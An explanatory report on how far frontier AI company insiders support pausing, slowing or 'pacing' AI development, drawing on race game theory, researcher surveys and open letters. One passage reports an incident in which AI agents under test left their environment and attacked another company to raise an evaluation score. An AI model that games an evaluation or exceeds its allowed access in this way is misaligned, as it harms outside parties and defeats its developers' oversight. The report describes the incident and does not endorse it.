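# AI company insiders' support for slowing or pausing AI development

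## What a pause, a slowdown and pacing mean, and why coordination matters

Since 2023, pollsters, campaigners and journalists have asked the people who build advanced AI whether its development should slow down or stop. In this report, "insiders" are current or recent employees and leaders of frontier AI companies, the firms that train the most capable general AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. The term excludes academics and other outside experts, who also have strong views on the question.

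In 2026, many insiders publicly support being able to slow down together, but few call for an immediate stop or want their own company to stop alone. In July, more than a thousand employees signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement requesting tools to control the speed of progress. Yet Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, said "they don't want a pause" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Whether these two facts are consistent depends partly on what "pause" means and partly on how companies compete.

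### Three words and four requests

A pause is a halt in training or developing more capable models, for a set time or until a condition is met. A slowdown is any deliberate reduction in the rate at which AI capabilities improve, short of a halt. In 2026, insiders adopted the word "pacing" for deliberately controlling the rate of progress, without stopping it, so that safety work keeps up. Any pacing plan that has a real effect is therefore a slowdown in which the state of safety work determines how fast capabilities should improve.

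Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, supports pacing AI development but rejects pausing it, so a headline that says he backs a "pause" would misstate his position. In his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress" (Amodei, 2026). Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he called stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable" and, in the same paragraph, argued for slowing down (Amodei, 2026).

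Any of these can be unilateral, when one company or country acts alone, or coordinated, when several act together under an agreement or a rule. Support can also be conditional. A person may back a slowdown only if rivals slow too, or only once AI systems reach a certain level of danger. The requests people make fall into four groups.

Some people want to stop now. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group outside the companies, disagrees with Amodei in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026). He argues that the best course is to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown.

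In September, Amodei asked for an immediate slowdown, in which companies would improve their models more slowly. He expected that progress would still seem fast afterwards.

A more guarded position is to slow down if others do. In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Marina Favaro and Jack Clark wrote that they expected Anthropic would slow down or temporarily pause if the means of checking existed and other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same.

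The July employee statement belongs to the last group, which wants to build the means to slow later. Its signers did not ask any company to change speed. People disagree about how necessary it is to prepare first. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that the US government could require American companies to pace today, and that preparation would mainly make pacing cheaper and more effective.

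News reports often merge these requests. Favaro and Clark asked only that the world have the "option" to slow or temporarily halt AI development if that proved necessary. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had taken the time "to advocate for a pause on AI development", and then gave the condition that labs in several countries agree to stop too. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced* quoted the sentence about the option in full, but some paragraphs later referred to "the call for a pause". A reader who remembers only that phrase will think Anthropic's request was similar to Lifland's.

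### A game with two companies

Suppose two equally strong companies each choose to slow down or race. The table gives their payoffs, with the first company's number listed first. The numbers are invented, and only their ranking matters for the first result.

| | Second company slows | Second company races |
|---|---|---|
| First company slows | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| First company races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

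If the rival slows, the first company gets 4 by racing and 3 by slowing. If the rival races, the first company gets 1 by racing and 0 by slowing. Racing is therefore the better choice whatever the rival does. The same reasoning applies to the rival, so both race and get 1 each, even though each would get 3 if both slowed.

This is the prisoner's dilemma, and Axios reporters applied the name to the AI companies in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield had already described the problem in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). A company that spends less on safety to gain speed improves its expected place in the race, which gives its rivals a reason to cut their own safety spending. The companies then end up in roughly the positions they would have held anyway, but with riskier products. Drug makers also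 profit from being early, but they do not usually compete by cutting safety. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield think the most likely reason is that regulation, liability and market pressure make unsafe products expensive for the firms that sell them.

Better information does not solve a prisoner's dilemma. Let *p* be the first company's confidence that its rival will slow. Slowing is then worth 3*p* on average, and racing is worth 4*p* + (1 − *p*), which is 3*p* + 1. Racing is worth exactly 1 more whatever *p* is, so even a company certain that its rival will slow would race. Something has to change the payoffs, such as a law that reduces the payoff from racing by more than 1.

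Now suppose that racing alone could cause an accident that hurts the racer too, so the payoff for racing alone falls from 4 to 2. If its rival slows, a company now gets 3 by slowing and 2 by racing. If its rival races, it still gets 1 by racing and 0 by slowing. Each company therefore wants to do whatever the other does. The game now has two equilibria, meaning outcomes that neither company can improve on by changing course alone. In one both companies slow, and in the other both race. Both companies prefer the one where they slow.

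In this version, the better choice depends on how likely the other side is to slow. If that probability is *p*, slowing is worth 3*p* and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*) = *p* + 1, so slowing is better once *p* exceeds one half. Trust and verification are now enough without a penalty, and the verification can be imperfect. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) describes a race between states to build superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, as the same kind of game, which it calls a "trust dilemma". According to the paper, the confidence that cooperation requires is always below certainty.

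*On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, which Joe Carlsmith of Anthropic wrote in a personal capacity, gives an example in which the chance of human extinction is 50% if a country builds superintelligence first and 60% if its competitor does. If the competitor is going to rush, there is a strong argument for rushing too. But if the risk is only 10% when neither rushes, then rushing against a patient competitor adds 40 percentage points of extinction risk, and winning may well not be worth that. Carlsmith also warns that parties who assume the other side will race can bring about the race.

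### Where the simple game breaks down

The argument here depends entirely on the cut from 4 to 2, which reflects a belief about accidents that not everyone shares. Carlsmith concedes that a party who thinks the danger isn't real may race regardless, and may not prefer that everyone slow down.

That last case is called Deadlock, and it is easy to produce. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses a repeated race in which two players who always develop unsafely earn a total of 68 each if nothing goes wrong, and two who always develop safely earn 59 each. Without accidents there is no dilemma, because both players do better when both develop unsafely. The expected unsafe total falls in proportion to the chance of losing everything, so on these figures both do better developing safely once that chance passes about 13%.

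Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh built a fuller model after the companies' leaders began to talk about pacing. In Fudenberg and Koh (2026), *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, two profit-maximising firms adjust their speed continuously while safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate. Whenever the more capable firm's technology is ahead of safety, there is some chance per unit of time of a disaster that ends both firms' profits. Call the summary measure of that risk λ. Let *g* be the speed of safety progress as a fraction of top development speed, α the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profit, and β the rate at which a rival's progress lowers it. Three cases follow:

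- If λ is below (1 − *g*)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium and lasting joint pacing is not. Both firms earn more by racing together, as in Deadlock.
- If λ lies between that value and (1 − *g*)α, racing and pacing are both equilibria, as in the game with the lone racer's payoff cut to 2.
- If λ is above (1 − *g*)α, pacing remains an equilibrium and all-out racing does not.

In one of their worked examples, the risk is 0.9, which is in the middle range between the cutoffs of 0.5 and 1. A firm with a small lead considers slowing until its rival catches up, while the rival races throughout. Slowing would earn the firm 0.3396 per unit of its starting profit, and racing at once would earn 0.3448. That small difference is enough for a profit-maximising firm to refuse to slow, even though both firms would do better if they paced together.

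Secrecy makes cooperation harder. When firms can see each other's new models only after a delay, a firm that breaks away gains a longer lead before its rival responds. In the middle range, pacing lasts only if the delay is short enough. Favaro and Clark at Anthropic pointed out that developers can hide a training run far more easily than a state can hide a missile silo. In September, Amodei proposed embedded evaluators, outside safety assessors with ongoing, employee-like access inside an AI company, to address the same problem.

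So an insider can consistently back a coordinated slowdown and refuse a unilateral one. If the rival races, a company gets 0 by slowing and 1 by racing. If both companies are bound to slow down, each gets 3 instead of 1. Anthropic's case against stopping alone has the same form. Favaro and Clark wrote that a pause by one lab would change who the front-runner is and accomplish much less than a joint one.

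The defence has limits, though. A company with a comfortable lead can use some of it to work on safety without falling behind, which Carlsmith calls "burning a lead". In Fudenberg and Koh's highest risk range, a leading firm gains by slowing briefly even if its rival never slows. An insider who thinks disaster is very likely therefore has a weaker excuse for waiting than one who thinks it moderately likely. Insiders who expect the condition never to hold also give up nothing by offering conditional support, so a consistent position doesn't prove that they are sincere.

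### Why the question became urgent in 2026

Recursive self-improvement means AI systems doing much of the work of building their successors, which may accelerate progress. Insiders use the term for both an endpoint and a process. In June, Favaro and Clark used it for the endpoint, a system that designs and develops its successor fully autonomously, and wrote that "we are not there yet". They also reported that Anthropic's model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May, but that people were still better at choosing which problems to work on. In September, Amodei used the term for the process, which he described as starting to happen across the industry.

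AI self-improvement can make racing alone more or less attractive. If it turns a small lead into a large one, a company gains more by racing alone, and the situation moves back toward the prisoner's dilemma. If it produces systems that are harder to control, racing alone becomes more dangerous and the company gains less. Faster progress also leaves less time for reputation and retaliation to encourage cooperation. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield pointed out in 2019 that very rapid progress could make the race resemble a game played once, in which companies have less reason to cooperate.

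Amodei gave two reasons for deciding that the industry had to slow down, self-improvement and an accident in July 2026. AI agents that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, another AI company, to try to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI disclosed the attack on July 21, and on August 26 it and two independent research firms published technical reports, which Forlini (2026) covered in *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face*. Amodei wrote that the damage was minimal, but that more capable agents as poorly aligned with what developers and users intend could have caused a catastrophe.

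### The kinds of evidence

Surveys are the only source that puts the same question to many people, but their results depend on who answers and how the question is worded. People who worry about AI may be more willing to fill in a questionnaire about its dangers, which would make the respondents unrepresentative (a selection effect). The 2023 policy paper *Coordinated Pausing* cites a survey of 51 experts in which 93% thought that labs should pause development if they detect sufficiently dangerous capabilities. Each respondent counted for about two percentage points, and a person could agree with the statement while believing that such capabilities were decades away.

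Signing an open letter carries some personal risk because the names are public. The weakness of open letters is vague wording, since people with many different opinions must be willing to sign the same text. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that warns of extinction from AI, complained that "address emerging risks" in the July statement could refer to the failures of present models or to machines replacing humanity. Zvi Mowshowitz, who strongly supports the statement, agreed that the phrase was deliberately ambiguous and thought this was the right choice (Mowshowitz 2026, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*).

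Leaders' speeches and essays are more detailed, and they come from people who have the power to act on them but also have a great deal of money at stake. Anthropic published its June proposal days after confidentially filing to sell shares to the public, and the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American that he did not think the proposal was "a genuine call to slow down". The timing is a reason to doubt the proposal's sincerity, but it doesn't show what the company's leaders believe.

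Conduct is harder to fake, because a company gives something up when it slows down, but the reason for a slowdown can be unclear. In November 2026 Amodei revealed that Anthropic had put off pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) for its next model by at least six weeks. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) called this a delay, while a post on the forum LessWrong, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), called it a pause. Amodei said the reason was to improve security and alignment. A chip shortage or a technical setback could cause the same gap, and outsiders would need to see inside the company to tell the difference.

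## Surveys of AI researchers on the speed of progress

In October 2023, AI Impacts, a Berkeley research group that studies the future of AI, asked 2,778 published AI researchers about the field's prospects, including how fast AI should progress. About a third preferred slower progress, slightly more preferred faster progress, and the rest were content with the speed at the time. AI Impacts sampled the research field as a whole rather than the frontier AI companies, so the result is a baseline for judging what insiders have said since.

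### The 2023 survey of AI authors

For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Grace, Stewart and colleagues collected about 21,800 names from papers published in 2022 at five leading conferences (NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) and in one journal (JMLR). They found email addresses for 92% of these people, and 18,459 of the addresses worked. They offered $50 for taking part, and 2,778 people replied, a response rate of 15%.

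For the question on speed, respondents chose the "rate of global AI progress over the next five years" that would make them "feel most optimistic for humanity's future". They had to "assume any change in speed affects all projects equally".

| Preferred rate | Much slower | Somewhat slower | Current speed | Somewhat faster | Much faster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of answers | 4.8% | 29.9% | 26.9% | 22.8% | 15.6% |

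The two slower options add up to 34.7% and the two faster ones to 38.4%, a difference too small to mean much. AI Impacts put most questions to random subsets of 5% to 50% of respondents. Even if half the respondents, 1,389 people, answered this one, the margin of error on the 3.7-point gap would be about 4.5 points. The peer-reviewed version, which Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues published under the same title in October 2025, gives the same results in round numbers. It reports them for 2023 only, so they show no trend.

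The instruction about all projects matters because it removes the race. In the two-company game described earlier, it leaves only the outcomes in which both companies slow down or both race. A researcher who would slow down only if rivals did too could choose "slower", since the question assumes that condition is met, without inspectors or treaties. Even so, only 34.7% chose a slower rate. Support for a unilateral slowdown was presumably lower.

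Preferring a slower rate is also different from supporting a pause, and the scale had no option for a halt. More than 4.8% of respondents may have wanted a pause. Someone who wanted a six-month halt could reasonably have chosen "somewhat slower", because six months is only a tenth of the five-year period. Someone who would back a pause only once AI systems became dangerous could have chosen "current speed" if they expected that point to be more than five years away. Respondents also didn't have to say who should slow AI down, or how, so a researcher who preferred slower progress may still oppose a law that forces it.

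Grace and colleagues published a comparison of industry and academic researchers that covers extinction risk and the long-run effects of advanced AI, but not the preferred speed of AI progress. The two groups gave similar answers. Both gave a median of 5% for the chance of human extinction or something similarly severe, and industry researchers were slightly more hopeful about extremely good outcomes (a median of 12.75%, against 10%). "Industry" also includes many employers besides the frontier AI companies, and a sample of published authors misses company staff who don't publish, including many engineers, managers and policy staff.

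### Why worried researchers may not want to slow down

AI Impacts also asked the same researchers to divide 100% probability among five possible long-run effects of "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The median respondent put 5% on "extremely bad" effects such as human extinction, and 57.8% of respondents put at least 5% on them. It also asked each respondent one of three questions about the chance of human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The median answers to the three questions were 5%, 10% and 5%, and between 41% and 51% of respondents, depending on the question, gave a chance of at least 10%.

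At least 23% of respondents must have seen at least a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome without wanting slower progress, since 57.8% saw such a chance and 65.3% preferred the current speed or a faster one (57.8 + 65.3 − 100 = 23.1). This assumes only that the people who were asked about speed resembled the whole sample.

A researcher's estimate of the risk of catastrophe doesn't determine whether they should favor slowing AI development. That depends on how much they think slowing would reduce the risk, weighed against the delay in AI's benefits. A researcher who thinks the risk is 20% at either speed has no safety reason to slow down, while one who thinks slowing would cut the risk from 5% to 2% has a strong one.

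Other answers suggest why many respondents may have thought *d* small or the price high:

- They were hopeful on the whole. Good outcomes seemed more likely than bad ones to 68.3%, although nearly half of these optimists still put at least 5% on extremely bad outcomes.
- They thought the most powerful machines were far off. Their combined forecast gave even odds of high-level machine intelligence by 2047, so the speed of the next five years may have seemed to have little to do with the danger.
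- They favoured a different remedy. About 70% wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority, twice the share that wanted slower progress.

Some of the respondents' most common worries were also about how people use AI. For instance, 86% said the spread of false information deserved "substantial" or "extreme" concern, and slower progress would not remove the tools that already exist. About 55% thought that people's concerns about future AI risks came largely or almost entirely from misunderstandings of AI research. That is hard to reconcile with the median estimate of a 5% chance of extinction, unless respondents meant that the public worries about the wrong things.

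### Criticisms and Katja Grace's replies

Of the people AI Impacts contacted, 85% did not answer, so the results may be skewed if researchers who find fears about AI silly were more likely to delete the invitation. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, responded to this concern at length in AI Impacts' *FAQ* of October 2025.

She argued that a rate of 15% is normal for a survey of this kind. An analysis of 199 surveys found a median response rate of 26%, but implied a rate of around 10% for invitation lists of more than 20,000 people. Her invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. Of those who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end, so few can have quit in protest at the questions about extinction. Respondents who had given little or no thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines gave a median extinction risk of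 5%, the same as everyone else. People who had studied as undergraduates in Asia were less likely to respond than average, and those who did gave higher estimates of extinction risk, so the sample probably understates concern in this respect.

Grace's replies defend the median extinction estimate well, but they tell us less about the question on speed, because two groups can agree on the risk and disagree about what to do. Her figures allow a rough test. Only 10.3% of respondents said they were particularly interested in the social impacts of such machines, and Grace treats this as an upper bound on the share who belong to the AI safety community. If all of them wanted slower progress, removing them would cut the share who wanted slower progress from 34.7% to 27% and raise the share who wanted faster progress from 38.4% to 43%.

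Grace also mentions a tiny informal poll which suggested that perhaps 10% of non-respondents did not respond because of their opinions. If none of those people wanted slower progress, and the other non-respondents had similar views to the respondents, about 32% of everyone contacted would want slower progress. Correcting for the bias that critics suspect therefore lowers estimated support for slowing, but not drastically.

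A second criticism, from Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, concerns how AI Impacts framed its questions about extinction. The article linked the survey to effective altruism, a movement that increasingly treats AI as a threat to humanity's existence. The movement's critics say this preoccupation draws attention from harms that AI already causes, such as discrimination and loss of privacy. Grace answers that half of the respondents considered everyday risks, such as misinformation and inequality, before the survey mentioned extinction. She adds that different versions of the extinction question produced similar answers.

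Wording greatly affected answers elsewhere in the survey. Respondents gave even odds that machines would outperform people at all *tasks* by 2047, but at all *occupations* only by 2116. Grace and colleagues report only one wording of the speed question, so it is unknown how the answers would change if it asked what companies or governments should do instead of what would make respondents optimistic.

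Some critics suspect that the results suit the survey's funder, Open Philanthropy, a foundation that supports work on AI risk. Grace replied that money for such surveys is easy to find, and that much of it went to respondents to reduce bias. This fairly answers the charge of slanted results, but not the milder complaint that researchers who worry about extinction tend to write questions about it. That complaint is weak for the speed question, which offered two slower options and two faster ones.

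### The survey of 51 experts

Also in 2023, the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute in Oxford, ran a much smaller survey. It invited 92 experts from AI companies, academia and civil society to rate 50 statements about what the leading AI companies should do. Of the 51 who replied, 93% backed a pause if a company detects sufficiently dangerous capabilities, a much higher figure than in the larger survey. *Coordinated Pausing* cites this result.

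The word "sufficiently" explains much of the gap between 93% and 34.7%, because it lets each respondent set the threshold. Someone could agree with the statement and still think a particular capability isn't dangerous enough to stop for. To disagree, a person would more or less have to believe that no discovery should ever make a company stop. The result shows that these experts widely supported the principle of a conditional pause, but it doesn't show whether they would want a company to pause if its rivals carried on.

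Respondents from AI companies agreed with the 50 statements slightly more on average than those from academia and civil society. That is mild evidence that insiders did not resist new duties for their own firms. But the average over 50 statements doesn't reveal how insiders answered the one about pausing, and the sample was very small. If a third of the sample, 17 people, worked at AI companies, one person changing their answer would move the group's result by about six percentage points. The institute also chose whom to invite, so even if everyone had responded, the results would apply only to the people it invited.

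### Surveys and interviews since 2024

Most later studies have asked about risks, benefits or forecasts instead of speed. The largest is a University College London survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. According to Tech Brew (2025), 54% said AI has more benefits than risks, 33% said the two are roughly equal, and 9% said the risks are greater. The answers date from the summer of 2024, before the first reasoning models.

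The London team also asked an open question, "What worries you most about AI?" In RAI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, they wrote that the survey suggests researchers are not. This conflicts with the AI Impacts results less than it seems to, because an open question picks up the worry that comes to mind first, whereas AI Impacts asked everyone for a probability. A researcher can put extinction at 5% and still name misinformation as the biggest worry. Grace notes that the London survey had a response rate of only 4%. She is comparing a rival's work with her own, but a low response rate leaves more room for selection effects.

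Neither finding settles what the researchers thought about the speed of progress. Someone who expects more benefits than risks may still want slower progress if it would keep most of the benefits and remove some of the risks.

Survey results depend on which researchers answer. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a smaller study, compares AI safety researchers with academics and engineers ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe). Participants rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). On whether people overstate the catastrophic risks from AI, safety researchers averaged 1.57, while academics and engineers each averaged more than 3.2. Of all participants, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about such risks, but only 17% agreed that safety work slows down progress. Many researchers who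 favour safety work therefore don't regard it as a form of slowdown, so pollsters should not treat support for one as support for the other.

The other study, *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), includes insiders. In August and September 2025, Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 leading researchers, some at universities and others at companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Twenty of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. The academics were more sceptical than the company researchers that it would lead to explosive growth, and the interviewees disagreed about how to govern it. The sample is too small to estimate percentages for the profession, but the results are a reason not to use academics' opinions as a stand-in for those of insiders, because the two groups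 differ on the automation of AI research, the development that made slowing down urgent in 2026.

Beliefs about timing have probably changed as well. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* surveyed forecasters in April and May 2026. The median expert gave even odds that by 2030 an AI model would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. These forecasts don't measure whether experts want slower progress, but researchers who accepted fast progress in 2023 because the danger seemed decades away have less reason to accept it if they now expect such systems within four years.

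In the most recent survey, reported in November by Sandle (2026) in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. This result is not directly comparable with the 34.7% from 2023, because AI Impacts had asked about global AI progress in general, and a researcher could want slower development of frontier models but faster progress in, say, medical AI. The newer figure also combines support for slowing with support for stopping, which supporters of the July employee statement took care to separate, so it does not show how many researchers favoured each.

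A majority could favor slower progress even if no one changed their mind. In 2023, "current speed" meant the speed of that year. If progress has accelerated since, the 26.9% who were content with that speed would now have to favor a slowdown to return to it. Together with those who already preferred slower progress, they made up 61.6% of the sample.

Repeating the 2023 question would help distinguish between these explanations. AI Impacts ran its survey again in 2024, and in October 2025 Grace still described the results as "coming soon".

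### A survey of company staff

Nobody appears to have published a representative survey of frontier AI company staff on whether to slow AI development. Pollsters have asked the US public similar questions, as Labow (2026) reported in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*. Surveying insiders would be harder, but the difficulties are familiar.

The first step is to decide whom to ask. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* proposes surveying company researchers about a conditional walkout and offers a starting list of seven firms: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek. Ideally, each firm would give its full staff list to an outside pollster, which would draw names at random from every kind of job. If the firms refused, the pollster could build a list from papers and public career profiles, but this would miss people who keep a low profile.

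The pollster would then have to weight the answers by job. Suppose safety staff make up 10% of a company and 60% of them favour slowing, while 20% of everyone else does. True support is 24%. If half of the safety staff reply but only a tenth of the others do, the raw result will be 34%. Weighting each group by its real size brings the figure back to 24%, if the people who reply are typical of their group.

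Staff would also need to trust that their employer could not identify them. Of the 1,134 people who had signed *Pacing the Frontier* by July 28, 267 withheld their names from the public list, although the statement included no request for any company to change speed. The pollster should keep the answers outside the companies and publish no results for small teams.

A standard technique called randomised response offers stronger protection. Each person privately rolls a die before answering a yes-or-no question. They answer yes if they roll a 1, no if they roll a 6, and truthfully otherwise, so no single "yes" reveals anyone's opinion. If the true share of supporters is *s*, the expected share of yes answers is 1/6 + (2/3)*s*, which lets the pollster estimate *s* from the answers. If 40% answer yes, the estimate is 35%. The added randomness makes the estimate less precise, increasing the margin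 of error for 1,000 respondents from about 3 points to 4.6.

The questions should keep the four requests apart, and respondents should answer all of them. Possible wordings are:

| Request | Statement to accept or reject |
|---|---|
| Stop now | Frontier AI companies should stop training more capable models now, for at least a year. |
| Slow down now | Frontier AI companies should start improving their models more slowly now. |
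| Slow down if others do | My company should slow down if all its main rivals verifiably do the same. |
| Build the means to slow later | Companies and governments should prepare ways to slow AI development, without changing its speed yet. |

The first two statements need a second version, in which the respondent's own company acts alone. A random half of the staff would see each version, and the difference between the halves would measure how much support depends on rivals doing the same. The third statement needs a follow-up question about how likely the respondent thinks rivals are to agree within two years. The answers would separate supporters who expect never to have to slow down from those who think they may well have to. Respondents should also be able to say that they want faster progress or don't know.

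Including the Chinese firms would be difficult, and some staff there might not feel free to answer. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) suggests a related survey of American and Chinese AI experts about the risks of AI and how best to address them. It predicts many contradictory answers and no clear majority, but says the survey might find unexpected agreement across borders. For staff, the third statement would be the most useful one to compare, because answers from both countries would give each side some evidence of how likely the other is to slow down, even though employees do not make the decision.

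## Open letters from 2023 to 2025 and who signed them from inside the companies

Nobody appears to have polled staff at frontier AI companies about slowing down, so the earliest evidence of their views is who signed public letters. Insiders signed four notable letters between March 2023 and October 2025. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed only one of them, a one-sentence statement about extinction risk that doesn't call for a slowdown. Two of the other three letters called for a halt.

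| Letter | Request | Signatures | Insiders who signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 22, 2023 | Stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months | 31,810 | At least three DeepMind researchers |
| Extinction-risk statement, May 30, 2023 | Make the risk of extinction from AI a global priority | About 690 | The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and about 100 of their staff |
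| SB 1047 letter, September 9, 2024 | Pass a California bill on testing and safeguards | About 120 | Current and former staff, including an Anthropic co-founder |
| Statement on Superintelligence, October 22, 2025 | Prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and the public backs it | 134,015 | 15 current staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, but no leaders |

### The pause letter of March 2023

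The first letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), came from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against extreme risks from technology. The signers called on all AI labs to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include "all key actors", and they wanted governments to impose it if the labs could not arrange it quickly.

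The institute asked for a coordinated pause, so a company leader who would stop only if rivals did too could have signed the letter without offering to stop alone. The institute quoted OpenAI, which had written that at some point the most advanced developers might need to jointly limit how quickly they increased the computing power used to create new models. The letter continued, "We agree. That point is now," but OpenAI's leaders evidently disagreed that the time had come.

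Nine days later, the organisers wrote in the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that they believed the companies "themselves would like a pause" but might feel competitive pressure to carry on. The letter offered a way round that pressure, so the leaders' failure to sign is some evidence that it wasn't the only obstacle. The evidence is weak, though, because a chief executive who signed before any rival did would have invited demands to stop first. The organisers also did not explain how anyone would verify the pause, as Kahn (2023) pointed out in *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100*. A leader who doubted that rivals would comply had a reason to refuse even a pause that everyone wanted.

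EMSNow's *Open Letter from Technologists with Plea to Pause AI Training* reprints the names of 28 leading signers, three of whom worked at DeepMind: Victoria Krakovna, Zachary Kenton and Ramana Kumar. Krakovna had co-founded the Future of Life Institute, so her signature is weak evidence of how the letter appealed to her colleagues. None of the 28 worked at OpenAI or Anthropic.

The full list may include some of their staff, but it is a poor basis for counting them. The letter leaked on social media before the organisers were ready, and pranksters added the names of people who had never signed. The Future of Life Institute later vouched only for the names at the top of the list. The total is also uncertain, because the institute's page shows 31,810 signatures and other accounts from 2023 give more than 50,000.

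### Elon Musk and xAI

Elon Musk is the most famous signer and the hardest to classify. When he signed in March 2023, he ran SpaceX, Tesla and Twitter, none of which trained frontier models, so this report counts him as an outsider. He founded xAI the same year and became the head of a frontier AI company.

Musk had long-standing ties to both sides of the argument. According to Kahn, he co-founded OpenAI as a nonprofit laboratory in 2015, was its biggest initial donor, and left its board in 2018. By 2023 he was criticising it for launching a for-profit arm and accepting billions of dollars from Microsoft. Hendrix (2023), in *AI researchers, executives call for pause on training new systems*, noted on the day the letter made news that Musk also funded and advised the Future of Life Institute.

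Anyone starting an AI company in 2023 stood to gain from a halt at GPT-4's level. OpenAI would have had to stop training stronger models, while a newcomer could hire staff, buy chips and train anything up to the threshold. The organisers answered a similar worry about foreign competitors by saying that six months was too short for others to catch up. The same reasoning applies to xAI, although six months would still help a company starting from nothing.

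Musk had also warned about runaway AI well before 2023, and his funding of the institute fits that concern. Either motive could have led him to sign, and we can't tell which from his signature. The letter called for a step back from a "dangerous race", and Musk entered that race within the year, which shows how little a signature commits anyone to.

Emad Mostaque, who ran the image-generator company Stability AI, and Connor Leahy, who ran the small AI laboratory Conjecture, also signed. Neither company had a model as capable as GPT-4, so the pause would not have stopped their work either.

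### Objections and the organisers' replies

OpenAI, Microsoft and Google had not commented on the letter when Kahn reported on it. An Anthropic spokesperson told him it was "helpful that people are beginning to debate different approaches" to safety and referred him to an older company post, but Anthropic neither endorsed the pause nor argued against it.

Andrew Ng, an AI researcher who then ran Landing AI, which helps businesses use computer vision, called the proposed moratorium "a terrible idea". He worked in the industry but outside the frontier companies. He argued that new applications of AI were already helping people in education, health care and food, and that there was no realistic way to carry out a pause unless governments enforced it. He thought that governments halting technologies they don't understand would be anti-competitive and set a terrible precedent.

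The organisers responded to the concern about lost benefits by saying that a pause would leave existing products and most AI research alone, because it covered only the largest training runs of a very small number of developers. That is a good answer for tools people already used, but it doesn't cover whatever the next generation of models would have made possible. Ng and the organisers disagreed less about enforcement than his tone suggests. The letter called for government action if the companies failed to agree, so the dispute was about whether such action would be wise.

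The organisers cited research on recombinant DNA, in which biologists combine genes from different organisms, as an example of scientists pausing their work. Researchers halted some of these experiments in the 1970s because of possible hazards, and the 1975 Asilomar conference produced rules for continuing the work. The precedent supports the claim that a field can stop and restart without lasting damage. It is less useful for addressing competition, since the biologists were not racing to sell a product.

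Critics also asked what "more powerful than GPT-4" meant. The organisers suggested setting a threshold on the total computation used in a training run, as a proxy for power. This would have made the request enforceable in principle, though a developer could still improve its models below the threshold by finding better training methods.

They conceded that the measures they wanted from governments would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months". They mainly hoped that the racing companies would use the pause to work out how to proceed more safely. A company leader could therefore reasonably have suspected that the pause would last longer than six months.

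Half a year later, Max Tegmark, who organised the letter, told The Guardian (2023) that he had never expected it to stop the companies. He said executives had not paused because they were caught in a "race to the bottom".

### Why experts signed the pause letter

Other signers besides Tegmark also had low expectations. For *Why They're Worried*, Struckman and Kupiec (2023), two computer science students at MIT, asked early signers why they had signed the letter. They emailed 143 people, made up of the first hundred signers whose addresses were public and nearly every early signer connected to MIT. About a quarter responded, giving 37 contributions. The students spoke to 21 of these signers, and the rest filled in online forms. They wrote the paper for a university course and describe their sample as exceptionally small and openly biased.

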